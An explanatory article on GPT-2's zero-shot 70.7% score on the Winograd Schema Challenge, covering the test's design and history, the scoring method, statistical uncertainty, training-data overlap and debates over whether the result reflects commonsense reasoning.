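# GPT-2's Zero-Shot Result on the Winograd Schema Challenge (February 2019)

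## The Winograd Schema Challenge before GPT-2

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI reported that its language model GPT-2 had correctly answered 70.7% of the 273 questions in the Winograd Schema Challenge, with no training on the task. Each question requires working out what a pronoun refers to, and the challenge's designers meant it as a test of common sense. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best earlier language model scored about 64% and people scored above 90%.

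A language model is trained to predict the next word of a text, so it can assign a probability to any sentence. GPT-2's result was zero-shot, meaning the model had not been trained on examples of the task. The usual alternative is fine-tuning, in which developers continue training an existing model on examples of one task.

### What a Winograd schema is

The challenge goes back to a pair of sentences in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis on computer understanding of language. The first is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The second replaces "feared" with "advocated", and readers then take "they" to mean the demonstrators instead of the councilmen. The grammar is the same in both, so readers rely on knowing that a council might refuse a permit because it fears violence or because the demonstrators advocate it.

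Nearly forty years later Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test made of such pairs. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, 2011) gave what became the standard example: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" is the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like this that differ in one or two words, and the difference changes what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The word that differs is called the special word, and the two sentences are called twins.

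*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a retrospective co-written by two of the test's designers, lists six conditions that a pair must meet. Three concern its form. The two sentences must be identical except for the special word, each must contain two noun phrases and a pronoun, and the pronoun must naturally refer to a different noun phrase in each. The other three exclude pairs that a machine could answer too easily or that a person would find difficult.

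In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the expanded 2012 version of the proposal, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern rejected the sentence "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" and its twin, which ends in "carcinogenic". Pills cannot be pregnant and women cannot be carcinogenic, so a program could ignore the rest of the sentence and match each adjective to the only noun it fits, using what linguists call a selectional restriction. They also rejected "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", whose twin ends in "slow". Either vehicle can go fast, but people associate racecars with speed much more strongly, and "racecar" and "fast" tend to appear together in text. Replacing the racecar with a delivery truck fixes the example. They called a schema "Google-proof" if a program could not solve it by counting how often words appear together.

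The last condition is that both twins should sound natural to a human reader, ideally so natural that the reader doesn't notice the ambiguity. Levesque and his co-authors tried a sentence in which Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner, where "he" clearly meant Bill. With "pleased" as the special word, the answer was unclear, because Frank might be pleased for Bill or pleased for himself.

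Each schema has twin sentences so that rules of thumb can't reliably solve it. For example, a program that always picks the nearest noun before the pronoun answers "the suitcase" for both twins in the trophy schema, which is right for "small" and wrong for "large". Any rule that ignores the special word gives both twins the same answer, and because the correct answers differ, it gets exactly one right. It therefore scores 50% on a set of complete schemas. If the examiner draws one twin from each pair at random, its expected score is also 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

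A system that reliably beats 50% must therefore be making some use of the special word, but the argument doesn't establish more than that. The racecar example also has twin sentences, and a program could get both right just by linking "fast" with racecars and "slow" with school buses. Nothing in the test's structure ruled out such clues, so avoiding them depended on the care of the people who wrote the sentences.

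### Levesque's case for the test

The Winograd Schema Challenge was proposed as a replacement for the Turing test. In 1950 Alan Turing had suggested that a machine should count as thinking if an interrogator could not tell it from a person after a long typed conversation. Levesque and colleagues agreed that machines should be judged by their behaviour, but thought conversation was the wrong behaviour to test. To pass, a machine has to pretend to be a person and make up details such as its height and who its parents are. Conversation also makes it easy to evade questions. ELIZA, a simple program from 1966, persuaded some people that they were talking to a psychiatrist, largely because a psychiatrist may say very little beyond encouraging the patient to go on. In the Loebner competition, a shortened Turing test, judges had five minutes with each contestant, and the winning programs filled the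 time with jokes and canned small talk. Two judges could also read the same transcript and disagree about whether the machine had passed.

A Winograd question has two possible answers, and an ordinary adult speaker of English knows at once which is right. A computer can mark the answers. Levesque and his co-authors thought that fifty questions would rule out guessing and take a person about 25 minutes. They had looked at an existing alternative, recognising textual entailment, in which the program judges whether one sentence follows from another. They liked the format but found its notion of "follows" too unclear, and the published examples too easy for success to indicate human-level intelligence.

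Levesque and his co-authors' strongest claim was that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly was very probably thinking in the full sense that we apply to people. They saw that defending this would draw them into the philosophical dispute that Turing had tried to avoid, so they settled for the weaker claim that such a system would very probably be behaving in a way that, in people, we would say shows thinking. Both claims rest on the same inference. The sentence doesn't contain the knowledge needed to decide whether "they" refers to the councilmen or the demonstrators, so whoever answers correctly must bring that knowledge from elsewhere. Levesque and his co-authors could think of no other explanation for people's success.

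They also believed that a machine would most likely pass the test if people wrote knowledge down explicitly in a formal language and gave the program procedures for reasoning with it. If statistical methods applied to large collections of text worked better, they wrote, "so be it". But elsewhere in the same paper they wrote that a system using statistics alone, with no world knowledge and nothing that simulates reasoning, would not be in the spirit of the test. This leaves unclear how they would have classed a system that learned whatever it knew about the world by predicting words. Davis (2015), in *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge*, was more open about the hope behind the project that AI researchers would see past the "false promise" of learning from text and return to the foundations of commonsense reasoning.

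Some colleagues doubted from the start that the test would do this. On 5 February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would lead to "new and ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without bringing progress on the problem of understanding. He liked Winograd's sentences but thought they were one type of example among thousands, and he feared that a prize would draw good engineers to a narrow puzzle and away from the larger question. That April, Ed Hovy, a researcher in language processing, told Leora Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could very likely crack the problem. At a conference in 2012, Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether a system's success on the test would alone convince them that it was intelligent.

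All three critics argued that a hard test can still be a poor proxy for the ability it is supposed to measure. None claimed that the questions were easy. Kocijan and colleagues, who published these exchanges eleven years later, concede that the critics turned out to be right.

### How the questions came to be written

Writing schemas was harder than the designers had expected. Levesque's first paper contained eighteen. Davis wrote another eighty-nine in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day for a month and producing three an hour, almost never more. The linguist Ray Jackendoff suggested four, and David Bender later contributed twenty. The published collection eventually grew to 150 schemas, and the stricter machine-readable version to 285 sentences. The last twelve of those sentences were added late, so many researchers kept reporting scores on the first 273, known as WSC273, to keep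 their results comparable with older ones.

The collection of schemas stayed small because English constrains pronouns in ways that nobody has fully described. The linguist Andrew Kehler reworded Winograd's sentence as "The demonstrators were denied a permit by the city council because they feared violence". Readers generally take "they" in this version to be the demonstrators, although the facts have not changed. Many promising sentences could not be made into a usable pair. Davis and his colleagues hoped to use "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite foolish", with "worthless" as the other special word. They rejected it because "foolish mistake" is a much more common association than "foolish book", the same problem they had with the racecar sentence.

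Trichelair and colleagues criticized the small size of WSC273 in 2018, pointing out that if ten programs guess at random, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the best of them will score above 55%. Kocijan and colleagues reply that the test was meant to distinguish a human success rate of about 95% from a machine rate of about 50%, and that a hundred questions are plenty for that. Both points are sound, because a random guesser's score on 273 two-choice questions has a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The set can separate people from random guessers with near certainty, but it is unreliable for ranking two systems that score a few points apart.

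Human accuracy on the challenge depends a little on how it is measured. The usual figure is 92.1%, from an experiment that Bender published in 2015. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016), in *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, report that he used 403 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, who answered forty questions each. Sakaguchi and colleagues got 96.5% by taking the majority answer of three workers on each question. Their figure should be higher than an average over individuals, because two workers who answer correctly outvote one who makes a mistake.

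People do not score 100% on Winograd schemas. Davis and colleagues tested 89 new schemas on students and alumni, two thirds of them not native English speakers, and the average scores were 92% on one set of halves and 93% on the other. Carelessness is probably only part of the reason for the errors, because even experts sometimes write a question whose answer is not obvious. On three of the 178 sentences, fewer than half of the participants chose the answer the designers intended.

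### The 2016 contest and the first scores

The challenge ran as a competition only once, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2016. The software company Nuance sponsored it and offered $25,000 for a system that scored at least 90% in each of two rounds and came close to human performance. The first round consisted of sixty pronoun problems, most of them adapted from published fiction and non-fiction. In one, a donkey wished that a wart on its hind leg would disappear, "and it did", and the contestant had to say what disappeared. The organisers kept Winograd schemas for the second round.

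These problems had no twins, so sentence structure might give the answer away. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) says that people on the organisers' side expected them to be easier than schemas for this reason, but the 2022 retrospective describes the aim as roughly equal difficulty. Some problems had three or more candidates, so random guessing would be right 45% of the time.

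Four teams entered six systems in the 2016 challenge. The best score was 58.33%, or 35 problems out of 60, eight more than expected from random guessing. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that unexpected punctuation in the input files had caused errors in the leading team's programs, and that no system scored above 48.33% before this was corrected. No team qualified for the second round, which was not held.

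The leading team, from the University of Science and Technology of China, described its method in *Commonsense Knowledge Enhanced Embeddings for Solving Pronoun Disambiguation Problems* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2016). The team represented each word as a list of numbers, learned from Wikipedia, so that words used in similar contexts had similar lists. A constraint during training, drawn from a large collection of causes and effects, required the list for a word such as "win" to be closer to the list for its effect, "happy", than to those for unrelated words. A neural network trained on ordinary examples of pronouns and their referents then judged which candidate matched the pronoun. Most other entrants relied on hand-supplied knowledge and had put in only what the published examples required, which did not help with new ones.

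The Chinese team's approach scored 52.8% on WSC273, less than one standard deviation above guessing. Higher scores had been reported on selected questions. In 2015, Sharma and colleagues chose 71 schema sentences that called for the kinds of reasoning their program could handle, and it answered 49 of them (69%) correctly. The same approach scored 50% on a different selection of 92.

In 2018, Ali Emami and colleagues in Montreal introduced the first system to do better than chance on the whole of WSC273. It scored 57.1%, a little over two standard deviations above chance, by searching the web for evidence. *A Knowledge Hunting Framework for Common Sense Reasoning* (Emami, De La Cruz and colleagues, 2018) describes an extended version. Given "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset", the program picks out the two events, yelling and being upset, and sends them to a search engine. If it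 finds a sentence in which somebody got upset with a woman and started to yell at her, that counts as evidence for Jim, because the person who is upset is also the person who yells. The program adds up such evidence for each candidate and chooses the one with the stronger total. Its queries contain the events but not the candidates' names, so it cannot use the association between "racecar" and "fast".

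Emami and colleagues searched the web because they thought there was too much common sense to store in advance, whether in a database or, with the techniques of the time, in a neural network. They thought even collections of billions of words were unlikely to cover it well. In the same year, Trinh and Le reached 63.7% with an ensemble of language models trained only on such collections.

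## How GPT-2 scored 70.70% without training on the task

OpenAI tested GPT-2 with a method that two Google researchers, Trinh and Le, had published eight months earlier in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (2018). The method turns each Winograd question into a choice between two sentences by replacing the pronoun with each candidate. The trophy schema, for example, becomes "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too large" and "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase is too large". A language model assigns a probability to each sentence, and the candidate in the more probable one counts as the answer. People write sensible sentences more often than absurd ones, so a model trained to predict their writing should assign the sensible version a higher probability.

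### Full and partial scoring

A language model works out the probability of a text one word at a time. It estimates how probable each word is given all the words before it, and the product of those estimates is the probability of the whole text. Trinh and Le tried two ways of comparing the candidates. Let B stand for the words before the pronoun, A for the words after it and c for the candidate that replaces it:

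Full(c) = P(B, c, A)

Partial(c) = P(A | B, c)

The vertical bar means "given". Full scoring chooses the candidate that makes the whole sentence more probable. Partial scoring chooses the candidate that makes the words after it more probable. The first score contains the second:

Full(c) = P(B) × P(c | B) × Partial(c)

P(B) is the same for both candidates, so only the middle factor can make the two rules disagree. In the trophy sentence, that factor is the probability the model assigns to "the trophy" or "the suitcase" right after "because", before it processes "is too large".

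The following probabilities are made up to show how a disagreement can arise.

| Candidate | Probability that it follows "because" | Probability that "is too large" follows it (partial score) | Product of the two (full score, leaving out P(B)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the trophy | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| the suitcase | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.00004 |

Partial scoring gives the right answer, the trophy, because "is too large" is twice as probable after "the trophy" as after "the suitcase". Full scoring gives the suitcase, because "the suitcase" is four times as probable as "the trophy" in that position, which outweighs the twofold difference in the rest of the sentence.

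If "large" becomes "small", the first column of numbers stays the same, because the model has not yet reached the word that changed. The suitcase still leads by four to one, and it is now the right answer. So when the special word comes after the pronoun, the extra factor in full scoring favours the same candidate in both twins, even though their answers differ. Partial scoring leaves that factor out.

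Trinh and Le found this problem in their own models' errors. A word that is rare in the training text, such as "trophy", starts with a low probability that the later words may not make up for. Of 102 questions that one model got wrong under full scoring, partial scoring corrected 64. That count leaves out the questions that went from right to wrong. There must have been many, since a net gain of 64 would have put the model at 86%, and none of their single models scored above 62.6%. Still, partial scoring beat full scoring on WSC273 for all ten models in their comparison. On the sixty problems from the 2016 contest, however, one model got 60.0% with full scoring and 53.3% with partial scoring, a difference of four problems that Trinh and Le attributed to the size of the set.

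Each score is a product of word probabilities, so Trinh and Le could also see which words most affected the choice. For each word, they divided its probability after the correct candidate by its probability after the wrong one. In 133 correctly answered questions whose special word follows the pronoun, the special word had one of the two highest ratios 97 times. They saw in this "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge". The result is weaker than it looks, because often only a few words follow the pronoun. Three words follow it in the trophy sentence, so picking two at random would include "large" two-thirds of the time.

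### From fourteen models to one

Trinh and Le reached 63.7% by combining fourteen models. One model trained on out-of-copyright books scored 56.4%, and a combination of ten models trained on books, news, web pages and Wikipedia passages scored 61.5%. The researchers then built a training collection specifically for the test. They ranked documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by how many sequences of one to four words each one shared with the test questions, giving longer sequences more weight, and kept the top 0.1%.

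This left nearly a million documents, most of them stories with long chains of events and many pronouns. The highest-ranked one includes a scene in which a boy whips a pony that won't jump a gate. A single model trained on this collection scored 62.6%, better than the previous ten combined, and adding four such models to the ensemble raised its score to 63.7%, or 174 questions correct. The selection used only the questions and not the answers, so the models still had no labelled examples, but Trinh and Le had fitted the training text to the test.

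In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues call the selection a pragmatic way to improve on one task, but they did not want to assume in advance which tasks GPT-2 would face. They instead collected web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, keeping only links with at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of approval. After they removed duplicates and all Wikipedia pages, about 8 million documents remained, or 40 GB of text.

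GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It is a Transformer, a type of neural network that can draw directly on any earlier word in the passage when predicting the next one. Trinh and Le's ensemble used an older type of model, which reads a text in order and keeps a running memory. The newer design alone doesn't explain the higher score, because Trinh and Le also trained a Transformer, on Wikipedia, and it scored only 54.1%.

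Size seems to have mattered more. Radford and colleagues trained four models, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and plotted each one's score with full and partial scoring. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2018), revised in 2019 to include GPT-2, gives exact figures for two of the sizes. The smallest model scored 55.68% with full scoring and 61.54% with partial scoring. The second largest, with 774 million parameters (762 million by the GPT-2 paper's count), scored 64.47% and 69.23%. With partial scoring, the smallest model answered 168 questions correctly, as many as Trinh and Le's ensemble of ten. The 774-million model got 189 right, and the full GPT-2, with about twice as many parameters, got 193.

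The training text probably helped too. OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, was about the same size as the smallest GPT-2 and had nearly the same design, but OpenAI trained it on books. In *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019), Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues measured it at 55.3% with partial scoring, seventeen questions behind the smallest GPT-2. A gap of that size on this test is only weak evidence that the training text helped.

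### What "zero-shot" covers

GPT-2 was given no solved Winograd questions, but people identified the ambiguous pronoun, listed the two candidates, wrote out the two sentences and chose the rule for comparing them. GPT-2 therefore did not have to detect the ambiguity or output what the pronoun referred to.

These choices can change the same model's score by a lot, as results for BERT show. BERT is a Google model from 2018 that learned partly by filling in missing words, using the text on both sides of the gap. Ruan, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Unsupervised Pretraining and Sentence Structure Modelling for Winograd Schema Challenge*, cut each sentence in two before the pronoun and used BERT to judge which version of the second half better followed the first. Without fine-tuning, the large version of BERT scored 52.0%, barely above chance. Kocijan and colleagues instead blanked out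 the pronoun and compared how well each candidate filled the gap. Large BERT then scored 61.9%, also without fine-tuning.

WSC273 has no separate practice set, so researchers who try several scoring rules see the test scores before deciding which to report, and could pick the highest. That risk seems small for GPT-2. The 70.70% almost certainly comes from partial scoring, which did better at both model sizes that Trichelair and colleagues tested, and which Trinh and Le had already recommended in 2018.

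### How much a score on 273 questions can show

GPT-2 got 193 of the 273 questions right. If these questions are a sample of all possible Winograd questions, the standard error of the score is √(0.707 × 0.293 / 273), or about 2.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65% to 76%. GPT-2's score was almost seven standard deviations above the score expected from random guessing, but still far below human scores.

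GPT-2's lead over the previous best is less certain. It answered 19 more questions correctly than Trinh and Le's ensemble, which got 174 right, a gap of 7.0 points. If the two scores came from separate samples of questions, the standard error of the gap would be about 4.0 points, and its 95% interval would run from about −1 to +15. Two equally good systems would then differ by 7 points or more, in either direction, about one time in twelve.

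This comparison ignores the fact that both systems answered the same questions. A paired test such as McNemar's uses only the questions that exactly one system got right. GPT-2 must have got nineteen more of these right than the other system did, but the test also depends on how many there were in total, which can't be counted without both systems' answers to each question. The gap would pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance if the systems differed on 93 questions or fewer. If their errors were unrelated, they would differ on about 121, too many for the gap to be significant. Two language models may well get many of the same questions wrong, which would lower that number and make the gap more likely to be significant, but the overall scores don't show whether this happened. All of these figures are approximate because they treat twins as independent questions.

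Radford and colleagues were cautious about the result. They gave it one short paragraph, called the dataset "quite small" and recommended Trichelair and colleagues' critique to help readers put the score in context.

### Whether GPT-2 had seen the questions

The schemas had been on the web for years, so they might have been in GPT-2's training data, which came from millions of web pages. Trinh and Le had already run into this problem when they ranked web documents by overlap with the test questions. A document near the very top contained some of the pronoun problems from the 2016 contest's collection, and they removed it.

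After training GPT-2, Radford and colleagues searched its training text for eight-word sequences from the test, ignoring capital letters and punctuation. Ten schemas had at least one match. The matches for two were spurious, and only one of the other eight schemas appeared in a context that gave away the answer.

Leakage on this scale could not have produced the result, because eight schemas contain at most sixteen questions. Even if GPT-2 got all sixteen right only because it had seen them, it answered 177 of the other 257 correctly, or 68.9%. The search would have missed reworded copies, so it doesn't rule out more leakage.

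### Later scores on WSC273

GPT-2 held the record for about two months. In April 2019, Ruan and colleagues reported 71.1%, or 194 correct answers, one more than GPT-2. They fine-tuned the large version of BERT on 1,882 pronoun problems that Altaf Rahman and Vincent Ng published in 2012. These problems are easier than true Winograd schemas. They also gave the network information about the grammatical links between words. Without that information, it scored 68.1%. In May, Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5%, or 198 correct answers. They first trained BERT on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences in which a program had blanked out the second appearance of a repeated noun, then fine-tuned it on Rahman and Ng's problems.

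Both teams measured their progress from Trinh and Le's 63.7%. Ruan and colleagues mention GPT-2 only in a footnote, where they explain that OpenAI had just announced the model and had not fully released it. Leads of one and five questions are too small to show that either system was better than GPT-2. Comparing the same model with and without fine-tuning gives stronger evidence that fine-tuning helped. In Kocijan and colleagues' experiments, it raised BERT's score from 61.9% to 72.5% and the first GPT's from 55.3% to 67.4%.

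Two more fine-tuned versions of BERT reached 75.1% and 75.5% later in 2019, according to the 2022 retrospective by Kocijan and colleagues. In November, Sakaguchi and colleagues reported 90.1%, or 246 questions correct, after fine-tuning RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on their much larger WinoGrande dataset. This lead was far too large to be due to chance, and the score was close to the human one.

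The closest comparison with GPT-2 is its successor, GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Zero-shot and with the same partial scoring, it answered 241 questions correctly, or 88.3%. OpenAI also put solved examples in the text before each question, without changing the model's parameters. GPT-3 scored 89.7% with one example and 88.6% with several. The three results are within four questions of each other, so the examples made no clear difference. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3 scored nearly as high as the best fine-tuned model at the time.

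However, GPT-3 had seen more of the test than GPT-2. OpenAI had meant to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. A later search for shared thirteen-word sequences flagged 45% of the Winograd questions as possibly seen. The researchers inspected the matches and found 132 schemas in the training text, though in a different format from the one used for testing. GPT-3's score was 2.6% lower on the questions the search did not flag. This suggests that memorisation added little, but the unflagged questions may have been easier or harder than the rest, and the researchers marked the result with an asterisk.

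After that, WSC273 mostly fell out of use as a measure of progress. Kocijan and colleagues note in the retrospective that most papers published after WinoGrande reported scores only on WinoGrande. *WinoWhat* (2025) still dates models' mastery of the original challenge to the 2019 results above 90%. Researchers now tend to assume that newer models will do well. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) uses Meta's Llama models, with up to 70 billion parameters, as examples of systems that do well on Winograd schemas, and compares them with specialised programs on pronouns from ordinary text.

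## Whether the score showed commonsense reasoning

GPT-2's score bears on common sense only by way of an argument:

1. A system cannot do much better than chance on these questions without commonsense reasoning.
2. GPT-2 did much better than chance.
3. Therefore GPT-2 had some capacity for commonsense reasoning.

GPT-2's score can't reasonably be attributed to guessing, which almost never produces 193 correct answers out of 273. Treating the score as a sign of commonsense reasoning also relies on the designers' assumption that the questions require it. That assumption is false if a program can answer them correctly by a method that people don't use.

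### Word association

The designers had tried to exclude questions, like the racecar one, that word association alone can answer. Trichelair and colleagues, who call such questions associative, checked how many remained. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house in a storm, and the owner has to "get it repaired". People repair roofs, not trees, so a reader can answer without knowing about the storm. Three annotators saw only the clause containing the pronoun and the two candidate answers. The researchers classed 37 of the 273 questions as associative because all three annotators saw a strong link between the clause and one candidate and no such link with the other.

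Trichelair and colleagues tested the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, the largest version available to them. With partial scoring, it answered 34 of the 37 associative questions correctly (91.9%) and 155 of the other 236 (65.7%). The associative questions inflated the overall score, but only from 65.7% to 69.2%, because there were so few of them. The model's score on the other 236 was almost five standard deviations above the score expected from guessing.

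Association doesn't explain most of the improvement over Trinh and Le's ensemble either. The ensemble got 31 of the associative questions and 143 of the others right, so 12 of this GPT-2's 15 extra correct answers were on non-associative questions. Trichelair and colleagues nevertheless attributed most of the recent progress on the test to flaws in the experiments, and only a small part to real improvement.

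Some of the 236 questions classed as non-associative may still be answerable by association, because they include 42 on which the annotators disagreed. But even if GPT-2 got all 42 right by association alone, it would still have answered 113 of the other 194 correctly, or 58%, a little over two standard deviations above guessing.

It is also hard to separate association from knowledge. Kocijan and colleagues discuss a question about which house "it" refers to when Joe has sold his house, bought a new one and "will be moving out of it on Thursday". In May 2021 Google claimed 481,000 results for "moving out of his old house" and two for "moving out of his new house". A program could answer from those counts, but the first phrase is common because people do move out of their old houses. Kocijan and colleagues concede that the designers' idea of a "Google-proof" question was much too simple.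 A language model uses far more context than a phrase count does, and the designers had no rule for how much context makes association count as understanding.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, looked for clues that annotators might miss by cutting the sentences down until, they expected, people could no longer answer them properly. One version deleted both candidates, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The other kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on WinoGrande still had to choose between the two candidates, in this case the trophy and the suitcase. It should have scored about 50% if the dataset had no artifacts (unintended patterns that give away answers). It scored 60.7% with the candidates deleted and 64.9% on the fragments. Leaving out the associative questions lowered these scores only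 to 58.1% and 59.9%.

Some questions evidently give away their answers, but these figures probably overstate how much that helped GPT-2. The RoBERTa model had trained on thousands of similar questions and could have learned clues from them. The version without candidates also makes more sense than Elazar and colleagues suppose. A person who reads "doesn't fit into because it is too large" and has to choose between a trophy and a suitcase can work out which goes inside the other.

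### Whether GPT-2 changed its answer when it should

A system that reasons about a situation should change its answer when the situation changes. Trichelair and colleagues tested this by swapping the two candidates in a question. In one question, Emma did not pass the ball to Janie "although she saw that she was open", and the first "she" is Emma. Swapping the names changes the answer to Janie. Three native speakers agreed that 131 of the questions still made sense after a swap and required the same reasoning.

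On these questions, the 774-million model's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 61.8%, and its answer changed, as it should, in 63% of cases. Random guessing would change the answer half the time, and always picking the same name would never change it.

These figures also give the number of questions the model got right both times. It got 89 right with the original names and 81 with the swapped ones, and it changed its answer on 83. A question it got right both times appears in all three counts, and every other question appears in exactly one. The counts add up to 253, so subtracting the total of 131 questions and halving the result gives 61. The same calculation works for the other systems.

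| System | Right with original names | Right with swapped names | Answer changed | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing (expected) | 66 | 66 | 66 | 33 |
| Trinh and Le's fourteen models | 83 | 70 | 58 | 40 |
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 78 | 69 | 64 | 40 |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters | 89 | 81 | 83 | 61 |

Trichelair and colleagues call the larger GPT-2's drop in accuracy significant, but the evidence for a real drop is weak. The model got 28 questions right only with the original names and 20 only with the swapped ones, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about three times in ten. The more serious failing is that it chose the same name or thing both times on those 48 questions, over a third of the total. It still got 47% of the questions right in both forms, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The two weaker systems scored 31%,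 so the larger GPT-2 improved most on the measure where favouring particular names helps least.

Elazar and colleagues proposed a similar check that uses the twins already in the test. Twin scoring gives credit only when a system answers both sentences of a schema correctly. Random guessing scores 25%, and a rule that ignores the special word scores zero. Their fine-tuned RoBERTa model scored 89.7% with ordinary scoring and 79.4% with twin scoring, or 108 of 136 pairs. On the fragments, its twin score was 33.9%, which fell to 25% when they left out the associative questions. Outside those questions, the fragments helped the model with single sentences but not with whole pairs.

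OpenAI did not report a twin score for GPT-2, but its ordinary score sets a minimum. Let b be the share of pairs with both answers right and o the share with exactly one right. Then

accuracy = b + o/2

For a given accuracy, b is smallest when no pair has two wrong answers, so that o = 1 − b. This gives

0.707 = b + (1 − b)/2, so b = 2 × 0.707 − 1 ≈ 0.41

One schema in WSC273 has three sentences instead of the usual two. Dropping one of the three leaves 136 pairs, and GPT-2 must have answered both sentences correctly in at least 56 of them (41%). If its success on one sentence in a pair were independent of its success on the other, it would have got both right in about 50% of pairs.

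In each of those 56 or more pairs, GPT-2 correctly changed its answer when only the special word changed. Association can also produce this result, as the racecar example showed. But the 37 associative questions belong to at most 37 pairs, so at least 19 of the pairs GPT-2 got right contain none of them.

This result counts against an earlier objection. Saba (2018) wrote in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?* that a large body of text could not help a program with the trophy sentence, because opposites such as "small" and "big" appear equally often in similar contexts. If that held across the test, GPT-2 would have given the same answer to both sentences in nearly every pair of twins and scored close to 50%. Saba also claimed that replacing "because" with "although", or "is" with "isn't", would barely change a model's probabilities even where it reverses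 the correct answer. He gave no measurements, and GPT-2's overall score does not settle that claim.

Elazar and colleagues concluded that three gap-filling models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, all performed at chance without fine-tuning. They replaced the pronoun with the correct answer, blanked out the special word and had the model choose between the two special words. In "because the trophy is too ___", for example, the choice was between "large" and "small".

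That conclusion rests on the WinoGrande sentences, where all six models Elazar and colleagues tried scored below 25% with twin scoring. On the original schemas, the largest RoBERTa scored 47.8% and the largest ALBERT 57.6%. Without the associative questions, they scored 42.5% and 54.8%. Elazar and colleagues gave these results less weight because the older test contains artifacts. But models given the cut-down sentences had scored at most 34.4% on the non-associative questions, even with fine-tuning, so artifacts of that kind are unlikely to explain all of ALBERT's score.

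Elazar and colleagues did not test GPT-2, and their task was different. Partial scoring keeps "large" fixed and compares the trophy with the suitcase, whereas their test keeps the trophy fixed and compares "large" with "small". A model that gives "small" a higher probability in general may choose it for both twins and get no credit, even if it also gives "large" a higher probability after "the trophy" than after "the suitcase". This may be why some models did worse than guessing. Their low scores are therefore not good evidence that GPT-2's correct answers were luck.

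### Pronouns as a proxy for common sense

In their retrospective, Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's designers, write that "it was a mistake to assume" that resolving pronouns requires commonsense knowledge and the ability to reason with it. The designers had looked at how people seem to solve the sentences and inferred that a machine would have to do the same. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the challenge succeeded in being easy for people and easy to mark, but failed as a test of commonsense reasoning.

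To conclude from high scores that resolving the pronouns doesn't require common sense, one needs evidence from outside the test that the systems lack it. Someone who still believed that the pronouns require common sense could take the same scores as proof that the systems had acquired some. Kocijan and colleagues point to basic errors that language models made elsewhere. GPT-3, for instance, failed on an example from a 1972 work on understanding stories. Such errors show that a model's common sense is unreliable, but the model could still have some. The errors also come from systems available by 2022, so they are not evidence about today's models.

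Their point about the test's coverage doesn't depend on any particular model. Only one schema deals with what people believe about other people's beliefs, and none deals with ethical choices. The right answer is always named in the text, whereas a reader of "I went to the hospital but they sent me home" has to infer that "they" means the staff. Saba had made the same criticism using a sentence about a boy who wants to be a guitarist because "it" is a great-sounding instrument. GPT-2's scoring method cannot resolve the pronoun in such sentences unless somebody first lists the unnamed answer, such as the guitar, as a candidate. A person who knows why a trophy won't fit in a suitcase can also use that knowledge to pack one, but a pronoun question does not test this.

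Another way to check for commonsense reasoning is to ask for explanations. In 2013, Charles Ortiz, who helped run the 2016 contest, and other researchers suggested that systems should have to justify their answers. The challenge's designers decided against it because they saw no clear way to mark the justifications. In *WinoWhy* (2020), Zhang, Zhao and Song tried using explanations for all 273 questions. They collected reasons from crowdworkers and had GPT-2 write its own by continuing a prompt that stated the correct answer and ended in "because". Five people then judged whether each reason was plausible.

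Most of GPT-2's reasons were poor. In one question, Bob has paid for Charlie's college education and "he" is very grateful. Given Charlie as the answer, GPT-2 generated reasons that included "he's the one who's given him the money to do so". This reverses who gave the money, and only one of the five judges accepted it. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether models could pick out good reasons that people had written. The wrong options included GPT-2's failures and reasons that belonged to the question's twin. Models that scored about 90% on the original questions still did poorly on this test.

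These results show that GPT-2 could answer correctly without being able to explain its answer, but not that it answered without knowledge. GPT-2 had learned to continue web pages, not to give reasons, so its explanation may not reflect what made one candidate more probable. Kocijan and colleagues observe that people also resolve these pronouns without noticing that they have drawn an inference. The poor explanations are better evidence against the test designers' larger hope that a system able to pass the test could use the same knowledge in other ways.

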